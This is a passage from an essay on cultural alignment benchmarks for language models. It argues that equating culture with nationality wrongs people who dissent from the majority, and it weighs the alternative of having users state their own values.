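Benchmark designers usually equate a culture with a country because survey data come grouped by country, but there is no good moral reason to do so. Even relativists, who think moral claims are true or false relative to a group's standards, have no special reason to choose the nation as the group. A person belongs to a country, a family, a profession and perhaps a religion, and the standards of these groups may conflict.

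Treating a country as if it had a single moral view can wrong the people who disagree with the majority. The 4% of Nigerian respondents who didn't call homosexuality unacceptable represent several million adults, and others may have hidden their views from the interviewer. If a gay man in Lagos asks a model whether his relationship is wrong, answering with the national view presumes that he shares his neighbours' values or that their values should decide how he lives. A Swede with religious objections to homosexuality could make a similar complaint about a model that presents the question as settled because most Swedes see it that way.

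The answer should still include national opinion as information. The man in Lagos may need to know the law and how his neighbours or employer might react, and leaving this out could put him in danger. A model can tell him that most Nigerians disapprove without treating that as a reason to think he is doing wrong.

Giving everyone the same answer wouldn't be neutral either, because models' default answers are closer to the views of some populations than others. A developer could instead let users state their own values, which avoids guessing them from nationality. But the answers would then follow the user's values even when someone else could be harmed, such as when a husband says he values obedience and asks whether he may hit his wife.
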